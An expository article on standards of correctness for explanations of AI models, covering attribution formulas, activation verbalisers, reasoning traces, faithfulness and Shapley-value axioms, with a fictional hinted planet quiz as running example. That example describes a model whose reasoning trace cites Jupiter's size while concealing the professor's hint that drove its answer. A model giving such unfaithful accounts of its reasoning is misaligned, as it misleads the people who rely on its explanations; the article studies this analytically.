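# Standards of correctness for explanations of AI models: attributions, summaries and reasoning traces

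## The three kinds of explanation and what they describe

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. A large language model contains billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from reading them why a given input led to a given output. Researchers therefore produce explanations, which are accounts short enough for a person to take in. Some of the demand for explanations is legal, because the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who deploy a high-risk system can interpret its output, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024).

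People explain language models in three main ways. An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A summary is a shorter account of the model's processing, either a text or a simpler model that imitates the original. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. The three come from different material, and a check that suits one can be meaningless for another, even though all three appear to answer the question "why did the model output this?"

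### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the stack's two components. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron layers process the information within each position. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one point in its processing, such as at the twelfth token after the twentieth layer. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the activation at the last position after the last layer.

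A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens that the model writes after it, the probability of the whole text is the product of the single steps:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different texts and answers. "The model's answer" can therefore mean the answer in one run or the spread of answers over many runs. The formula also shows that every step takes as input the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

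### One question with a hint in it

Researchers often study explanations with multiple-choice questions that contain a hint, because they know what they added to the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a question, always naming a letter that the model had not chosen without the hint.

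The following fictional example has that form. The run counts and the model's words are invented. The prompt has six lines: a hint giving the professor's opinion that the answer is B, the question of which of four planets takes the longest to turn once on its axis, and the options A (Mars), B (Jupiter), C (Venus) and D (Earth). The right answer is C, since Venus takes about 243 days and Jupiter about ten hours. The model answers B in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it.

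The simplest attribution for this prompt comes from deleting one line at a time, running the model another 100 times, and subtracting.

| Deleted line | Runs that end in B | Score of the line |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | |
| A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. | 10 | +0.60 |
| Which of these planets takes the longest to turn once on its axis? | 85 | −0.15 |
| A. Mars | 71 | −0.01 |
| B. Jupiter | 30 | +0.40 |
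| C. Venus | 88 | −0.18 |
| D. Earth | 70 | 0.00 |

The professor's line has the highest score. The Venus line has a negative score because the model answers B more often when the right answer is removed from the list. The −0.01 for Mars is well within the chance variation of 100 runs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also splits multiple-choice prompts into lines, so each answer option gets its own score; other methods score single tokens. Every number in the table comes from the model's outputs on changed inputs, which the researcher collects after the run being explained. Some attribution methods compute gradients inside the model, which measure how fast the output would change under a tiny change of the input, but researchers also apply these methods after the run.

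Each score compares the prompt with a second prompt, called the baseline, and is hard to interpret without knowing what that baseline is. In the table, the baseline is the prompt without the line. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different one, which keeps a token's position in the prompt but treats its content as unknown, as if any token in the vocabulary could stand there. In the planet example, a researcher could instead replace the professor's line with "Someone thinks the answer is B". If the model still answers B in 55 runs, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.15, because it now measures only what the professor's standing adds to the hint rather than the effect of the whole hint.

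A written summary describes a model's internal activations, such as the list of numbers recorded at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to write. An activation verbaliser turns these numbers into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of the activation, and the second produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly.

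For the planet question the description might read: "Astronomy quiz with four options. A Harvard professor has endorsed option B. The answer comes next and is probably B." The activation dates from the middle of the processing, but the verbaliser writes its text separately, and the model that answers the question never receives that text. (The prompt mentions Stanford and not Harvard, a slip that matters further on.)

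A summary can also be a simpler model. After watching the model answer a thousand hinted questions, someone might propose the rule that it outputs whatever letter a professor names, and the right answer if no professor names one. This rule is based on a collection of inputs and outputs and describes the model's behaviour across all of them, whereas the verbaliser's text describes one moment in one run.

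The reasoning trace requires no extra tools. In one of the 70 runs that end in B, the model gives this reasoning, without mentioning the professor: "A larger planet takes longer to turn. Jupiter is by far the largest planet in the list. So the answer is B."

This text exists before the answer does, which sets it apart from the attribution and the summary. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the difference as an order of sampling. With a reasoning trace $r$, the model first draws the trace and then draws the answer $\hat{y}$ given both the prompt and the trace:

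$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

If a user instead asks afterwards how the model reached its answer, the reply $z$ is a self-explanation, and the order is reversed:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

A self-explanation can't have affected the answer, because the model writes it afterwards. A trace comes before the answer and may have affected it, so people who read a trace as an explanation are reading part of the process they want explained. The formula for the trace also allows the hint to affect the answer in two ways. The hint can change what the model writes in the trace, and it can act directly at the last step, where the prompt is still an input.

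### Interventions

Deleting the professor's line is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a trace, made to see its effect. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on activations. They gave a model a sentence to complete with the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) intervened through the trace. They had a model write a trace with a hint in the prompt, moved the first sentences of that trace under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the text 100 times. If the model still gives the hinted answer more often than usual, the hint influenced the answer at least partly through the words of the trace.

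Observing many runs is not enough to determine how much a sentence contributes to the answer. In the planet example, nearly every trace that contains "So the answer is B" leads to the answer B. Yet the sentence may contribute almost nothing, because the two sentences before it had already made B nearly certain. Testing its contribution requires a run without the sentence.

### What has to be fixed before an explanation can be correct

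The subtraction that gives the professor's line a score of 0.60 is correct, but we can't yet say whether the score is correct as an explanation. We can't yet judge the summary or the trace either. We first need to specify what each one explains, what it claims, and which facts would make the claim true.

Researchers can change what they are explaining without noticing. The 0.60 comes from runs in which the model wrote a new trace each time. Another researcher might keep the trace about Jupiter's size unchanged, delete only the professor's line, and look at the final step. The probability of B might then fall only from 0.97 to 0.95, since the trace already ends by naming B, and the hint would score 0.02. Both measurements are correct, but the first explains how often the model ends up at B, while the second explains one step after one particular trace. A third researcher might want to know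 how much professors' opinions matter to the model in general. Haufe and colleagues distinguish such global attributions, which depend only on the model, from local ones, which also depend on the particular input.

An explanation's claim is the specific statement about the model that people read it as making. The verbaliser's sentence about the Harvard professor can be read as making at least three claims. As a claim about the prompt, it is false, as the prompt shows. As a claim about the content of the activation, it might be nearly right if the numbers encode only a famous American university. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly describes a mention of dogs, when the text is a baking recipe, as unlikely to be a true explanation of the underlying computation, but stops short of calling it false. The third possible claim is that the model used the professor's opinion to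 arrive at B. Neither the prompt nor the content of the activation can settle that, since an activation may carry information that no later step uses.

A standard of correctness specifies which facts about the model make an explanation right or wrong. For the claim that the model used the opinion, a reasonable standard would be whether intervening on the part of the activation that encodes the opinion changes the answer. A researcher who shows only that the opinion can be read off the activation has not tested whether the model used it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made as one of four basic ways in which explanations of models fail.

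The trace about Jupiter meets one standard of correctness and fails another. Its argument is valid, because the conclusion follows from the two premises, but it gets the astronomy wrong, since Jupiter rotates faster than any other planet in the list. Neither fact determines how faithful the trace is, meaning how accurately it represents the way the model produced its output. A model could well arrive at B through this bad reasoning, and the trace would then be a good explanation even though the answer is wrong.

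*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the general idea into a formula. Let $q$ be a question about the model that has a definite answer, $q(\mathfrak{C})$, which one could find by running or altering the model $\mathfrak{C}$ on the inputs of interest. Let $S_e(q)$ be the answer that someone would derive from the explanation $e$. A measure $D$ gives the size of the error, and a distribution $\mu$ fixes which questions count and how heavily. The total error of the explanation is then the average

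$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

In the planet example, a reader can use the table to predict how often the model answers B without the professor's line. The prediction is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$, which matches the runs, so the error is zero. A reader can also add up the two scores to predict how often the model answers B when both the professor's line and the Venus line are removed, which gives $0.70 - 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.28$. If an actual test gives 0.45, the table is off by 0.17. Whether this error counts against the table depends on whether anyone took it to predict the effect of removing both lines.

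Besides $\mu$ and $D$, the framework includes a set of allowed explanations, such as all lists of one score per line. Once all three are fixed, it is objective which explanation has the smallest error, though several may tie. But researchers choose the three, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that they can do so in a way that makes a favoured explanation win. It asks only that they report their choices.

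Many methods leave this choice open. Haufe and colleagues complain that popular attribution methods are presented as algorithms without a statement of the problem they solve, so the algorithm becomes the definition of importance and nothing could show its scores to be wrong. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11 percent formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) proposes replacing the question of whether something is an "explanation" with the question of which specific questions people can answer with it.

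Moshkovitz and colleagues add a practical test for whether a claim is definite enough: an experiment could refute it. "The professor's line was important" fails because it lacks a baseline and an amount. It would pass if revised to "Without the professor's line, and with a new trace each time, the model answers B at least 50 percentage points less often", because a few hundred runs of the model would show whether that is true.

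## What faithfulness is and what it is not

Researchers who evaluate an explanation of a language model usually check whether it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible when it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose engineers attach a second component to a model and train that component to write explanations like those people wrote for similar questions. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, because the training rewarded that, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model computed.

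Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will weigh reasons that played no part in the prediction, whereas an unconvincing explanation would at least make the judge wary.

They conclude that people's opinion of an explanation can't count as evidence of its faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't already know how the model reached its output, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. They also reject comparisons with explanations that people have marked as right, since people mark what a model should rely on. Most people asked which lines of the planet prompt matter would choose the question and the line about Venus. Few would choose the professor's opinion, although the model's answer depended on it heavily.

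### Usefulness, fidelity and validity

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlights don't show which words the model relied on. Sun treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

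Fidelity is how often a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, gives the same outputs as the original. For example, the rule "choose whichever letter a professor names" might match the model's output on every test question that quotes a professor. If the model actually chooses whichever letter anybody names, the rule describes the wrong process, and a question that quotes a plumber would reveal the error.

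A valid argument doesn't make a reasoning trace faithful either. Suppose the professor in the planet prompt names C, and the model writes that Venus takes far longer to rotate than the other three planets, so the answer is C. The facts are right and the conclusion follows. But if the model answers B without the hint, the trace has left out something the answer depended on.

### Soundness and completeness

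An explanation of a model is sound if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it includes everything relevant to its claim. Failing either test can misrepresent the model. Suppose an explanation is meant to list every line in the planet prompt whose deletion lowers the frequency of answer B by at least 10 percentage points. Only the professor's line and the Jupiter line qualify. A list with only the professor's line is sound but incomplete, while a list of those two lines plus the Earth line is complete but unsound.

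In *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025) formalise soundness and completeness for three forms of explanation: feature importance (also called attribution), counterfactuals (statements of how the output would differ if the input were different) and rules. They define explaining as sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and as complete if explanations are available for the model's outputs on any input. They give at least one metric for each property in each form, and regard explanations as correct to the extent that the explanations satisfy these metrics.

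Their completeness means coverage, so a method that produced one true but trivial remark for every input would be complete, although each remark left out nearly everything of interest. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) instead defines completeness as how well an explanation generalises. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which defines it similarly, describes a trade-off in which counterfactual methods favour soundness, while methods that condense data into attribution scores give up some soundness for completeness. "Without the professor's line, this prompt leads to B in 10 runs of 100" is exact but covers only one prompt, while "The model follows professors" covers thousands of prompts but is false of some of them.

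### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation of a large model will be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's process and loses information, so the two must diverge on some inputs. Anyone who looks for such counterexamples will find them, as researchers already had for one method after another. If every method is judged unfaithful, the judgment is of little help in choosing between them.

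They propose grading faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions, or for one group of similar inputs but not another. They left it to others in the field to define such a grade formally. The average error $L_\mu(e)$ from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is one candidate, since it grades an explanation by the answers people derive from it.

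The argument is convincing for an explanation meant to represent the whole process, but less so for a narrow claim. "Without the professor's line, the model answers B in 10 of 100 runs" leaves out billions of operations and is still true. Losing information makes an explanation incomplete as an account of everything the model does, but it doesn't make the individual statements even slightly false.

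### The same outputs or the same steps

Singh and colleagues restrict their definitions to the model's input/output behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms that a neural network learned in training. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model.

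Let $E$ be an explanation of a model $M$ that is detailed enough to run like a program. For each input from a distribution $D$, $E$ predicts a state $s_i$ at each layer $i$, where the model's actual activation is $x_i$. $E$ is explanatorily faithful to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ at every layer. The definition does not fix a measure of closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the choice of measure and the precision required depend on what the researcher wants to do with the explanation.

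Two small programs show the difference. Both add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | adds the numbers one at a time | multiplies $n$ by $n+1$, then halves |
| Values computed for $n = 4$ | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 20, 10 |
| Output for $n = 4$ | 10 | 10 |

The explanation "it keeps a running total" is behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to A. Their outputs agree for every $n$, so revealing this difference requires an intervention rather than tests on inputs and outputs. If someone changes the 6 in program A to a 7 before the last addition, the output becomes 11, as the explanation predicts. The same intervention is impossible in program B because it has no 6 to change.

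The programs also cast doubt on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many published tests but did not endorse it. If it were true, an explanation method would be unfaithful whenever it gave different explanations for two models that always agree. A method that correctly told program A from program B would therefore fail a test based on this assumption.

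An explanation can match every step of a model's computation without being a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of the network's computation on an input is always available and even amounts to a proof that the network gives that output. Nobody would learn much from this record, although it matches the model perfectly.

### Whether the model contains one explanation

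Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that there is something definite for an explanation to match. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour on a set of inputs in terms of the structures it learned. They hold that it is unique, and support this with an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories predict new observations so well that their success would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that, similarly, a network that predicts new data well must contain structures that correspond to something in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network. If that account predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm its interpretation of what those activations represent, it would be a strange coincidence if it did not roughly describe the network's own process.

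This is a good reason to take a successful account seriously, but a much weaker reason to think that only one account could have succeeded, because an account has to be translated into the network's numbers before anyone can compare the two, and there may be several translations. For example, program A never holds the number 20, but a researcher who is allowed to rescale values could read its final total of 10 as "half of 20", and then the multiplication account fits program A as well. It even predicts the result of an intervention. If the researcher raises the total from 10 to 11, the imagined 20 becomes 22, and half of 22 is 11.

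In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in real networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in more than one way, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to enumerate its parts. They found 85 parts, called circuits, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

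They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be implemented. They tested these candidates with interventions, which is a stricter test than comparing outputs. They found 159 ways of locating the algorithms in the network for which every intervention had exactly the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

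The experiment gave similar results with other small networks and logic gates. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match of the other kind. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there is little behaviour to test rival explanations against. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to about four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large language models needs to show why it would.

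Despite this result, an explanation that predicts the wrong effect of an intervention is still wrong. One that passes the test can be called "an algorithm that fits this network", but researchers need a further argument to call it "the algorithm". Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the model, or they could tighten the criteria, for instance with ideas from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model matches a detailed one.

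### An input that the model uses and the target ignores

Even when nobody disputes what a model computes, people can disagree about whether an attribution is right. Haufe and colleagues show this with an example small enough to work by hand, given here with one sign changed. A model has to predict a target $y$ from two inputs. The first input is the target plus some noise $n$, and the second is the noise alone:

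$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The noise is independent of the target. A perfect model subtracts it:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

For example, $x_1$ could be a patient's blood pressure, $n$ the part of it that comes with age, and $y$ the part that comes from a disease. Age is unrelated to the disease here, but knowing a patient's age helps to interpret the pressure. Statisticians use the term suppressor variable for an input like $x_2$, which improves the prediction but is not informative about the target by itself.

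Suppose an attribution method gives $x_2$ a score of −1. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. In the table, $y$ and $n$ each have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Question about $x_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the output change if $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays fixed? | It falls by 1 |
| How large is the mean squared error of the best linear model without $x_2$? | 0.5, compared with 0 |
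| Does $x_2$ alone carry information about $y$? | No |
| How does the output change if the noise $n$ itself rises by 1? | Not at all |

A score of −1 is exactly right as a claim about the function that the model computes, and zero would be wrong. An engineer who trusted a score of zero and removed $x_2$ would ruin a perfect model. But any score other than zero is misleading if it is read as a claim that age is connected with the disease in the world. The last row also describes the model, but together with its usual data. When the noise rises, both inputs rise, and the subtraction cancels the change.

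Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to give an input a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property, and many popular methods lack it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods assign in a two-input linear case, to find out which of them give weight to a pure suppressor. Faithfulness tests that delete an input and check whether the model gets worse don't detect this problem, because deleting the suppressor $x_2$ does make the model worse.

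*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a doctor who sees a high score for a variable known to be unrelated to the disease and wrongly concludes that the model is not trustworthy. Similarly, when a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is exploiting that variable or removing its influence from another input.

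Still, the property applies to claims about the world, while faithfulness is about the model. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know that the model computes with $x_2$, and Haufe and colleagues count this among the legitimate purposes of an explanation. The score of −1 is faithful to the model, but the doctor has read it as a claim about the world.

### The causal story that readers take from an explanation

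In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a predictable misreading should count against the explanation itself. They study two-part systems in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the highlighted words were provably the predictor's only input.

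That guarantee still allows the selector to determine the class itself and encode it in the position of the highlights, for example by highlighting words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The predictor could then recover the class without using the words' meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the highlighting patterns carry enough information for this. A classifier given only the patterns reached between 35 and 42 percent accuracy on a news dataset where chance is 25 percent. They note that nothing prevented the predictors from using the pattern, but that this result doesn't prove they did.

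In another of their cases, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but passes on only "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the result, but a reader will think that the system misjudged a mild complaint.

Readers of a highlight assume a causal story, for example that the system first condensed the text and then decided from the condensed version. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a second requirement to faithfulness. The explanation must describe the causal process accurately, and the process must behave as readers will assume from the explanation. They list six things people could reasonably take a highlight to mean, including that the highlighted words are sufficient for the decision and that the system chose them before deciding.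 They argue that the two-part systems guarantee none of the six.

Their remedy reverses the order, so the predictor first classifies the full text and the selector then picks words to highlight. A check confirms that the predictor gives the same class from those words alone. Readers can therefore take the highlighted words as evidence that supports the decision, since the procedure guarantees this, but not as everything that went into it.

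One objection is that readers differ. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the assumed story depends on the task and the use, and that designers control the causal process but not how people interpret it. The same highlight could then be correct for an engineer and incorrect for a patient, with no change in the model. The proposal also seems to bring back the human judgement that their earlier paper had ruled out of tests of faithfulness.

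The second worry can be answered, because people can report what they take an explanation to mean without judging whether it is true, and experiments on the model can settle that. The first worry is harder to remove. A designer can print the intended claim next to the highlight, but some readers will ignore it, and there is no obvious number of misreadings at which a true statement becomes a bad explanation. It seems better to judge separately whether the stated claim is true of the model and whether the people who use the explanation understand it as that claim. If the stated claim is only that the predictor saw no other word, the highlight of "disappointed" passes the first test but fails the second badly.

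## What an attribution score says about a model

The meaning of an attribution score depends on the formula used to compute it, and four common formulas show how much that meaning can vary. In all of them, $f$ is the function the model computes, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input to be explained, and $x'$ is the baseline.

The gradient score is the slope of the output in the direction of one input:

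$$G_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

It describes the effect of tiny changes to $x_i$ alone and needs no baseline.

The deletion score measures how much the output drops when one input alone goes back to its baseline value:

$$D_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_n)$$

The 0.60 for the professor's line in the planet prompt is a deletion score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. All inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and the method adds up the slopes along the way:

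$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The score is the part of the total change in output that comes through $x_i$ on this particular route.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the inputs are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. Now switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of $x_i$ is the average change in output at the moment when $x_i$ switches:

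$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ have switched before $x_i$. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, estimates Shapley values. The deletion score is one of the differences being averaged, the one where $x_i$ switches last.

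### A product and a maximum

Two small models show how the formulas can give different scores. The first multiplies its two inputs, and the second outputs the larger one. For both, the input to explain is $(1, 1)$ and the output is 1. Each table cell gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Model and baseline | Gradient | Deletion | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
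| $x_1 x_2$, baseline $(1,0)$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$, baseline $(0,0)$ | undefined | 0 and 0 | undefined | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first row, deleting either input makes the product zero, so each input gets the full 1. For the Shapley value, the inputs switch on one at a time, and the product rises from 0 to 1 only at the second switch. Whichever input switches second therefore gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. For integrated gradients, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the line. The slope in the direction of each input is the value of the other, $\alpha$, which averages 0.5 between 0 and 1.

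With the baseline $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ already has its baseline value, so its attribution score drops from 0.5 to 0, even though the model and the input are the same as before.

The maximum is the case most likely to mislead. Both deletion scores are 0 because the output stays at 1 as long as either input remains. These zeros mean that neither input is necessary while the other is present, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores both inputs, since removing both brings the output to 0.

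The gradient is undefined because, as *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out, the maximum has no partial derivatives where its inputs are equal. The inputs are equal all along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so integrated gradients is undefined too. It is defined away from the diagonal, but its scores change abruptly from one side to the other. At $(1, 0.9)$ it gives 1 and 0, and at $(0.9, 1)$ it gives 0 and 1, while the Shapley values only move from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55.

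Each number in the table is correct for its own formula, but the formulas measure different things. A score also depends on which output it explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley values for a model's probability, the log-odds computed from it and the final yes-or-no decision. For the same model, the sign of a score and the most important input could differ between these outputs.

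### What the axioms require

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by proposing axioms, requirements that every attribution method should meet for any model. The main axioms are below, with wording adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues and from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. |
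| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets a score of zero. |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal scores. |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same scores. |

Deletion scores do not satisfy efficiency, because they add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the maximum, while the output rises by 1 in both cases. In the planet example, the deletion scores of the professor's line and the Venus line add up to 0.42. If the model answers B in 45 of 100 runs with neither line in the prompt, adding both raises the frequency of B by only 0.25. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, the Shapley values of the two lines are 0.515 and −0.265, which add up to 0.25.

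Gradients also violate efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. They treat this as a fundamental weakness. It is a weakness if the score is supposed to account for the rise from the baseline, but zero correctly describes the effect of small changes around $x = 2$.

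Integrated gradients satisfy efficiency for smooth functions. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* shows that the original proof does not cover deep networks in general, because some of their components have no derivative at some points, and that a valid proof needs extra conditions.

There is a good case for implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a variant of SHAP that violates the axiom because it works through a network layer by layer. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, it gives the last input half the credit if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, but only a quarter if it multiplies the last two first. But the axiom also requires identical scores for the two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to $n$ by different steps. An attribution that satisfies it therefore describes the function a model computes but can't show which steps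 the model takes to compute it.

### The argument from uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experiment. If an attribution does badly in a test that alters the input, the cause may be the method, but it may also be the model or the unnatural altered input. (The next section takes up such tests.) An argument from axioms avoids this problem. For the Shapley value it goes as follows:

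1. A correct attribution method satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry.
2. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
3. So the Shapley value is the correct attribution method.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises show only that no other method is correct, and possibly none is. The argument also needs the premise that some method is correct, which presupposes that there is a definite question to answer with the scores.

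The second premise is a theorem about games, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short way to prove it. Suppose a game has value 1 if all members of a certain group take part and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives everyone outside the group zero, symmetry gives the members equal scores, and efficiency makes these add up to 1. Every other game is a weighted sum of games of this kind, so linearity determines its scores too. The product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the game for the group of both inputs, so each gets 0.5. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, their maximum equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, so $x_1$ gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

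Whether the axioms determine a unique set of scores also depends on which axioms are chosen. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, claimed that a similar list guarantees uniqueness without symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a model that multiplies three inputs and a method that always switches them on in the same order. The third input gets a score of 1 and the others get 0, yet the method meets all the remaining requirements. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness for a list that includes a form of symmetry.

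A larger difficulty is that the theorem is about games, and treating a model as a game requires deciding what the model outputs when some inputs are "absent". The theorem doesn't specify how to do this. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several options, including setting absent inputs to a baseline, as above, and averaging the output over the examples in the data that match the inputs still present.

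Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two are always equal in the data, where both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, the Shapley values are 1 and 0. With the averages over matching data, they are 0.25 and 0.25, because $x_2$ predicts the output as well as $x_1$ does. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this with a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs. The method based on matching data gave all seven non-zero scores.

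Both results are Shapley values, so each satisfies the axioms for its own game, but only the first satisfies the dummy axiom for the model itself. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that some researchers want attributions that behave like the second, since these can reveal that a model's output depends on a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because there are so many versions of the Shapley value, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to choose one.

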